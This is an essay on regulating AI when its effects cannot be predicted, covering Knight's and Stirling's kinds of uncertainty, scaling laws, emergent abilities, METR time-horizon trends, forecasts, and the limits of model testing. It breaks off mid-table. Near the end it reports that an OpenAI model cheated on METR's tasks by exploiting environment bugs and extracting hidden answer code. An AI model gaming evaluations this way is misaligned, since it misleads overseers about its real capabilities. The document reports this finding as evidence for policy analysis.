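# Governing AI when its effects cannot be predicted: the main uncertainties, precaution and adaptive regulation

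## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, writing code and using a computer. Governments that want to regulate them must act even though the people who build and study these systems cannot reliably predict what the next one will be able to do, how it will behave, or how its use will affect society. Safety rules in most fields start from an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Without that estimate, lawmakers can restrict a technology before anyone has proved harm, which is roughly what precaution means, or they can write rules that they expect to revise as evidence comes in, which is called adaptive regulation. Which approach makes sense depends a good deal on what kind of knowledge is missing, and the word "uncertainty" covers several kinds.

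In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release to see whether the models could give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The tests could not rule this out, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the episode in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare. The companies acted on a possibility they could not exclude, which is a weaker basis for action than a finding that the models were dangerous. They faced a small version of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting while exposed to harm.

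Companies have to run such tests because of how they make the models. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In the first stage of training, the model works through this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they dislike, and alternate this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they build the model into a product, perhaps with a filter that blocks harmful requests, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it.

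A model's knowledge of chemistry and its skill at coding come from the data and the adjustments made during training, and engineers do not write them in by hand. Developers therefore have no specification to consult to find out what a finished model can do, and researchers still understand poorly how these models work internally.

### Knight's distinction

Most later discussions of risk and uncertainty start from *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921). Knight, an economist, reserved "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, and used "uncertainty" for situations in which they do not.

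Knight's first example of risk is a champagne maker, some of whose bottles burst. The maker cannot predict which ones will, but the share is nearly constant, so the loss becomes a production cost, like wages, and customers pay for it in the price. Someone who owns one house cannot treat fire this way, because the house either has a fire or does not. Knight explains that insurance simply pools the losses of enough owners to make the total steady, so that each can pay a fixed sum instead of facing a small chance of ruin.

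There are two ways to find the probability of an event. One is to calculate it from first principles, as anyone can do for the chance of throwing a six with a perfect die. The other is to count past cases, as insurers do for house fires because they cannot calculate the chance of a fire that way. Counting requires a group of sufficiently similar cases. Knight's uncertainty applies when a situation is too nearly unique to belong to such a group, so a person has only an opinion to go on, and perhaps an opinion about how good that opinion is.

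New AI models fit this description fairly well. A new model has no record of earlier releases, and the models that came before it differ in exactly the abilities that people are worried about. Writing on synthetic biology in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018) argue that actuarial methods fail for any new technology that has little operating history or very rare accidents, and that risk assessors then fall back on expert opinion.

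Knight also briefly mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement, but he did not give them a separate name.

### Stirling's four conditions

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, separates how confident people are about what could happen from how confident they are about the probabilities (Stirling, 2012, *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*). Combining these two kinds of confidence gives a table with four cells, shown here with an AI example in each.

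| | Outcomes clear and agreed | Outcomes unclear or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Good basis for probabilities** | Risk: wrong answers in a routine, repeated task | Ambiguity: emotional attachment to AI companions |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty: a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help | Ignorance: harm from an ability that nobody thought to test for |

A firm faces measurable risk when its model answers the same sort of customer question thousands of times a day. Staff can check a sample, count the wrong answers and work out what each one costs. As with the champagne cellar, the firm can use past losses to estimate future ones, but only while the model and the questions stay the same, and developers often update models after release.

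The biological weapons case belongs mainly under uncertainty, because the possible outcome is clear but nobody knows how often to expect it. Bengio and colleagues note that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers hold back people who want such weapons, even if a model gives them information.

Ambiguity, the least familiar of the four, arises when people disagree about which outcomes matter or what counts as harm. Better statistics do not settle such disagreements, which can continue even after everyone has seen the outcome. Stirling's example is the dispute over genetically modified crops, in which some people were concerned about human health and others about rural livelihoods or the control of intellectual property. They were mostly not arguing about how likely an agreed harm was. AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, seem to be another example. They have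 tens of millions of users, and according to Bengio and colleagues a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. Even if researchers measured that share exactly, people would still disagree about how to weigh it against the comfort that other users get, or about whether attachment to a program is itself a harm.

Nobody can give a current example of ignorance, because anyone who can name a harm is no longer ignorant of it. But new abilities do sometimes emerge unpredictably in AI models, so there are probably harms that nobody has thought of. Halogenated hydrocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are a clearer example from the past. They had seemed inert and benign. Stirling points out in a 2010 article in *Nature* that nobody had formally characterised this harm as a possible risk in the early stages, and that the warnings came from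 dissenting voices.

How a person regards a body of knowledge is partly a matter of judgement, so he does not offer the table as an objective sorting of good knowledge from bad. The same case can fall in several cells. The 2025 tests involved uncertainty about how likely an attack was. They could also involve ambiguity, if experts disagreed about what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice, and ignorance, if a model could help in some way that no test covered.

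The vocabulary also varies between literatures, so readers have to check which meaning a source intends. In psychology and economics, "ambiguity" commonly means that the probabilities are unknown, the condition Knight called uncertainty. *Aging and wisdom*, an article on how decision-making changes with age, uses the word this way.

### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts often use a broader term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

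- the model that describes how the main driving forces relate to each other
- the probability distributions for the key variables
- how to value the possible outcomes

Knight was concerned with the probabilities, and the valuing of outcomes overlaps with Stirling's ambiguity. The item about models is new, and it matters because probabilities usually come from models. Lempert and colleagues illustrate it with World3, the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, which projected economic collapse as natural resources ran short. Economists objected that World3 had no prices. In a real market, a scarce resource becomes expensive, and people use less of it or find substitutes. A model with that feedback can start from the same data and reach a different conclusion, and no test available at the time could determine which structure was right for the century ahead.

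Some economists who study AI and jobs expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages significantly. They disagree because they have different mechanisms in mind, so a survey asking each of them for a probability would record the disagreement but not the reason for it.

The definition also includes disagreement. Even if one expert is quite sure of a model and its probabilities, a decision is deeply uncertain when other people who have a say in it are equally sure of something else. This is probably the right definition for a regulator who has to act before the disagreement is resolved, though it will seem too broad to anyone who thinks some of the parties are simply wrong.

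### What the standard methods require

The distinctions would be a matter of vocabulary if the ordinary tools of regulation worked equally well in all these situations. They don't. The usual method for choosing under risk is to calculate an expected value. An analyst lists the outcomes that could follow from an option, gives each a probability p and a value u, and adds up the products:

expected value = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

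The analyst then recommends the option with the highest total. Lempert and colleagues criticize the method for long-term problems, but grant that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold.

Each kind of missing knowledge affects a different part of the expected-utility formula. Under uncertainty, the analyst can list the outcomes but has no good source for their probabilities. Under ambiguity, the parties disagree about the outcomes' utilities or about which outcomes to list. Under ignorance, the list omits some outcomes and nobody knows how many, so even a correct calculation over the listed outcomes can favour the wrong option.

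Insurance depends on the same quantities. An insurer sets a premium by multiplying the frequency of a loss by its average size and adding a margin, which it can do only after counting enough losses. In hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong and design a protection against each item. They don't need exact probabilities, but they do need to identify the hazards first. For example, the safeguards of 2025 were possible because someone had already thought of biological weapons.

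Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, applies this argument to current AI law. She argues that the EU and the US have built their approach on risk management, which depends on knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI, and that such rules cannot prevent harms nobody could have foreseen. She concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and she would put more weight on redress afterwards, partly through insurance. Her diagnosis follows from Knight, but her remedy is harder to reconcile with his argument, because an insurer with no record of past losses has to guess the premium or cap payouts at a low level. Her argument also applies mainly to ignorance, so it gives no reason to drop safeguards against harms that people can already identify.

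### Can a careful person always state a probability?

Many decision theorists think that Knight's distinction makes too much of the absence of statistics. Stirling quotes a blunt version of the claim: "it is always possible to obtain a probability". These theorists argue that a probability can express how strongly a person believes something will happen, as well as how often it happens. A careful person can find the number by asking, for example, at what odds she would bet. The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the theory of subjective expected utility, which puts these personal probabilities into the same formula as before. Bayesians, who treat all probability in this way, hold that this is the only coherent way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. On this view, declining to give a number doesn't help much, because a company that releases a model has acted as if the probability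 of disaster were low enough.

Knight conceded that when a person deals with one isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person turns their opinion into something like a probability and acts on it. He gives the example of a man who knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each. If the man has to bet, he must treat the chances as equal, even though someone who has seen inside knows that three in four are red. Knight thought few decisions are isolated, since most people face many of similar size over a lifetime and the errors partly cancel. He made an exception for decisions that stake someone's whole fortune or life. The worst scenarios for AI are of that sort, so by his account the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty would matter least to a lone decision-maker when the stakes are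 highest.

Stating probabilities as numbers also has practical advantages. Two experts may both call a danger "negligible" and mean quite different things. Stirling and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods for eliciting probabilities can expose such differences and produce predictions that later observations can contradict. This check works well for common events but poorly for very rare ones, because years can pass without anyone learning who was right.

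The Bayesian reply therefore seems correct about one person making one choice. Public decisions involve many people, whose probability estimates can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $10 million and would certainly prevent an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, so it pays for itself if the probability of the accident is above 1%. One expert puts the probability at 0.2% and another, equally well qualified, puts it at 2%. The expected loss is $2 million on the first estimate and $20 million on the second, so the first expert advises against the safeguard and the second advises buying it, although both have reasoned coherently.

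If the regulator averages the two estimates, her decision depends on which average she uses. The ordinary average is 1.1%, which makes the expected loss $11 million and the safeguard worth buying. The geometric mean, a natural choice for estimates that differ by a factor, is about 0.63%, which makes the expected loss $6.3 million and the safeguard not worth buying. The rules of probability keep each expert consistent, but they do not determine which average is right. The regulator could listen to both experts and form her own probability, as a Bayesian would advise, but everyone who disagreed with the decision would treat her number as one more opinion.

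Gaps this large do occur. Stirling compared 63 studies of the economic costs of the damage that different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. The studies estimated costs rather than probabilities, and they did not concern AI. But the field was one of the most mature in quantitative risk assessment, so it would be surprising if experts on a much newer technology agreed more closely.

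Lempert and colleagues, writing about climate policy, observe that people who know which assumptions favour which policy tend to choose subjective probabilities that support the policy they already want. Asking experts more carefully does not solve this problem, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Lempert and colleagues accept that evidence can bring the parties closer together on some quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but they think it cannot do so on others, such as whether a new technology will make emission cuts much cheaper.

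Stirling still accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty and that these can be powerful tools. But he denies that they can be combined into a single objective answer, and he recommends ranges, scenarios and tests of how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions. Such a test is easy to run in the invented example, because the decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 1%. Two experts who will never agree on a number may still make progress on that question. If they cannot, there are rules for choosing without probabilities, such as taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but those rules have problems of their own.

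Ignorance is harder for the Bayesian to handle. A Bayesian can reserve a probability, say 3%, for "some harm that nobody has thought of", and the probabilities will still add up to one. But the formula also requires a value for that outcome, and nobody can say how bad an unspecified harm would be. The 3% might justify general measures, such as watching a model closely after release or keeping the ability to withdraw it, but the companies could not have used it in 2025 to decide which filter to build.

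## Predicting what AI will be able to do, and when

The companies that tested for biological weapons risks in 2025 had finished models to test, but a government that wants a safeguard ready before a model exists has to rely on a forecast. Developers can forecast a planned model's average prediction error quite well, but they can't tell from it which skills the model will have. For the field as a whole, forecasters can use a well-known trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but they disagree about how steep the trend is and how long it will last.

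### What scaling laws predict

In the first stage of training, a language model practises guessing the next word of a text. Its prediction error is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Averaged over a large body of text, this error falls smoothly as developers use more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Researchers call the relationship a scaling law, and in its simplest form it is a power law:

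error = a × C^(−b)

A language model's error can be estimated as aC^(−b), where C is the compute used to train it and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), put b at about 0.05, which means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), a reduction of about 11%. A developer can therefore train a few small models, extend the fitted curve, and estimate the error of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute.

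Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and that developers and investors use them in major investment decisions. They add that these laws are patterns in past results and may break down at amounts of compute or training data that nobody has tried.

Even a scaling law that holds perfectly predicts only a model's average error in predicting text, and nobody has a formula for working out the model's skills from that average. Multi-digit sums, for example, make up a tiny share of internet text, so a model could go from failing at them to solving them while its average error barely changed.

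A lower error also does not guarantee a more useful product. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed in 2025 as its largest model, improved about as much as scaling laws implied, but OpenAI later discontinued it. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that users in blind comparisons did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, which was probably much smaller and cost $10 per million units of output, compared with $150 for GPT-4.5. They also note that many people dispute that GPT-4.5 was a disappointment, because it did much better on a range of technical tests. Most users may not ask the kinds of questions where the difference is noticeable.

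### Sudden jumps and how testers score them

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) got almost nothing right on a set of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), after which scores rose sharply.

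Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer. When they rescored the GPT-3 models' sums by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was gradual. Developers have since replaced the models in both papers, but the argument applies to any test with all-or-nothing marking.

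Suppose an answer takes 50 steps and testers count it as right only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

A plot of accuracy per step would show slow, steady progress, while a plot of accuracy on whole answers would show the model going from hardly ever being able to do the task to usually being able to.

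The scoring argument explains the jump, but a regulator may still have to worry about it. If a harm requires every step in a chain to succeed, as breaking into a well-defended computer network might, the all-or-nothing score is the one that tracks the harm. The regulator may have to worry well before that score is high. Someone who has an 8% chance of success per attempt and can freely try ten times has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

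Schaeffer and colleagues offer some hope for forecasting, since a tester who can measure accuracy per step could extend that smooth line and calculate the chance of completing a whole task. But the calculation magnifies small errors. For a task of 50 steps, a forecast of 97% accuracy per step implies a 22% chance of success. If the true accuracy is 99%, that estimate is almost 40 percentage points too low. Real models also check and repair their own work, which breaks the assumption that steps succeed independently. And the method only works for tasks someone has already thought of, so it cannot help with the ignorance described in the first section.

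It is also unclear which scale is right for measuring AI capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about big leaps or small increments need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter", and that nobody has such a scale for AI. Benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions) can usually rank models, but they don't measure how much better one is than another. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate would be transformative, and raising it further would matter less.

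Later work has not settled how well anyone can forecast performance on particular tasks. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable emergent jumps in ability are, and could not yet tell whether new methods would make them easier to forecast.

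### Gains after the main training run

A forecast based on training compute also does not account for what developers and users do with a model after training. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. This was one of the sharpest jumps on record, and it required no extra training.

Developers have since built this into so-called reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, and often compare several attempts, before they give a final answer. The longer a model works on an answer, the better it tends to do on hard mathematics and science questions, so its ability depends partly on how much computing power the user pays for. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although larger initial training runs still help. They give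 the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of tests.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The studies that Bengio and colleagues cite suggest that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year, with an uncertainty range of two to six. Over three years, the low rate would cut the requirement to an eighth and the high rate to less than a two-hundredth. A regulator who used the size of training runs to predict when an ability would appear could therefore find it sooner than expected, and in much smaller models.

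### The time horizon and its doubling time

Forecasters who want to predict dates mostly look at the whole field rather than at single models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced their favourite measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

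To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time people need for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a one-half probability of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and about 25 minutes for 80%.

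A time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works, since models usually finish several times faster. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or contractor than of someone who already knows the project. A model with a two-hour horizon may also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

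The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, but the estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Progress may have sped up, but some of the change comes from the tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The long tasks are the weakest part of the set, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR's best estimate was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

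These differences matter a great deal when someone extends the line. Take a horizon of 16 hours and project it two years ahead:

- If it doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times and reaches about 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year.
- If it doubles every 7 months, it doubles about three and a half times and reaches about 170 hours, roughly a working month.

An 89-day doubling time would give about 4,700 hours, more than two working years. Even the starting point is uncertain, because METR noted on its chart in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

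In results that METR published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's new task set includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months.

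That doubling time means growth of about tenfold a year, the same rate that *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had calculated from the January data. The post predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could rapidly increase spending on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for correct results, only while it was a small part of their budgets. Hobbs and colleagues cite a similar estimate, in which compute for this training grows tenfold a year until about 2026 and then only about fourfold. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, though the new tasks make it hard to compare with the old one.

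Nearly all these tasks have answers that a computer can check. In November METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works well where success is easy to check, but developers find it harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

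Trends outside software differ too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, often with less robust data. In the figures Hobbs and colleagues take from it, the horizon doubled every 2.5 months for science questions and every 20 months for driving. The horizons themselves differed even more, at 741 minutes for science questions and under 2 minutes for operating a computer through its screen. A regulator interested in, say, biological laboratory work would have to guess which of these trends applies there.

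### Scenarios and forecasts

In a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030 instead of projecting a single trend. Each scenario assumes a different doubling time, among other inputs.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumption about the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Doubles once more, then stops growing |
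| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks of hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before |
| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take people a month, under high-level direction | Keeps doubling at the rate of 2025, every 7 months for software |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and pursue broad goals on their own | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before |

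The study gives no probabilities for its four scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of them, and the experts they consulted expressed low confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress. The UK government took a similar approach in July 2026 with five scenarios, ranging from a slowdown to a take-off. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* presents them as tools for testing policies, not as predictions.

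The accelerating scenario is extremely sensitive to how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … months. That series adds up to only 70 months, so the horizon would pass every possible length in under six years. If each doubling takes 30% less time, the sum is about 23 months. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary and work out the alternatives. The capabilities in their accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. METR's chart is too noisy to distinguish 3% from 10%.

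Part of the table is already out of date. The study uses information up to October 2025, when the best 50% horizon for software in its data was 137 minutes. Its stalling scenario therefore levels off at about four and a half hours, and the working-week horizons reported in November are almost nine times as long. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD assumed.

Forecasters who commit to dates disagree by decades. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (skilled general forecasters) when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the July 2026 estimates were August 2028 for "weakly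 general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The AI Futures Project predicted much faster progress. In the fast version of its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by late 2026 AI could do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it could do tasks that take them more than a year.

Much of this gap comes from differing definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Metaculus's "weakly general" system only has to pass a short list of tests, while its stricter question also requires, among other things, the robotic skill to assemble a model car. AI Futures was forecasting software work. All these dates could be right, so a minister who hears that "AGI" is two or twenty-four years away should first ask what the forecaster means by the term.

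### Does AI speed up AI research?

The remaining disagreement is largely about how much AI will speed up AI research. If AI systems help researchers build better systems, which then help even more, each doubling could come sooner than the last. If they help only modestly, or if something else limits the pace, the doublings will continue at the same rate or slow down.

In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple in the next few years, so that AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance, which rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, an ability AI did not yet have.

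The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

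That estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Earlier measurements may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that the index measures performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

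It is even harder to tell how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR guesses about 80%. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

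Anthropic employees gave a much larger number. In informal polls they said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster worker does not make a whole company equally fast. A standard formula shows why. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

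Suppose that AI makes 55% of the work of building a better model 12 times faster, while the other 45%, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The work as a whole then goes about twice as fast, and it would go only about 2.2 times as fast if AI did its share instantly. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement about bottlenecks. People who expect explosive progress think that AI will also take over the slow 45% or find ways around it, while sceptics think that some of it will stay slow however capable the models become.

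Experiments could slow progress, since researchers may need a long time to learn whether a new method works at full scale. Energy could also limit it. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that if compute keeps growing at its current rate, a single training run in 2030 could need about 6 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 that all data centres in the United States use now. They think this is feasible but expect power to start limiting growth around then. Money could run out earlier. The largest runs already cost around $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion, which investors will pay only as long as they expect a return.

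METR saw no evidence of any bottleneck large enough to stop progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of the past two years were too high. *AI 2027* expected AI to solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by the summer of 2025, but the best score at that time was about 75%. In replies to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), commenters noted that one curve in the scenario had the 80% time horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and one commenter could not see how any model would do eight times better within the year. Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic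 model, at 4 hours in early 2026, soon after the scenario's date.

Other forecasts were too low. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues were still extending the seven-month trend, which implied that AI would complete software projects of several hours with 80% success in 2027 or 2028. Mythos Preview reached that level on METR's tasks within months. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute considered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They gave an even chance that AI would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and an even chance that it would solve 75% of them by 2030. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the hardest, research-level problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to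 1.3 this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, though its range started at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's.

Naam thinks the most important error is still that estimates are too high. From data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI, he calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments of his own, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times higher. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten still leaves the benchmark estimates three or four times higher than those from real work, which seems a fair measure of how much messier real work is.

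Errors like these matter to a regulator mainly because they make the forecast dates wrong. A hundredfold overestimate is fewer than seven doublings. If the horizon on real work doubled every four months, as it does on benchmarks, it would catch up in a little over two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but if growth is that slow, the delay would be longer and would keep growing. An underestimate would leave less time to prepare, and one may already have occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

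## What tests of a finished model can and cannot show

Once a developer has trained a model, people can test its abilities instead of forecasting them. Testers give the model questions or tasks, score what it does, and infer how it would perform or behave in public use. These inferences are often wrong. Researchers call the difference between a model's test results and its performance in real use the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release became harder in the year up to February 2026.

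A model's success in a test is stronger evidence about its abilities than a failure. Breaking into a well-defended practice network shows that the model can do so, while failing shows only that it did not complete those tasks with those instructions in that amount of time. A company that releases a model because its tests found nothing dangerous is relying on this weaker evidence.

### Does the test measure the ability it names?

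A company that wants to know whether its model could help criminals break into computers can't let the model attack real people's computers, so it uses practice problems. In ExploitGym, a set of 898 such problems, the model has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had produced a correct answer to any of 198 of these problems before July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some of the problems were impossible, because it is not always easy to work out whether a flaw is exploitable and ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some that are not. If all 198 were impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, and a reader could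 mistake the missing 22 points for a limit on the model's ability.

Other tests instead overstate what a model can do. Many use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer through shortcuts, and Bengio and colleagues note that this inflates scores.

A model can also inflate its score by cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran its time-horizon tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating attempts.

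| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
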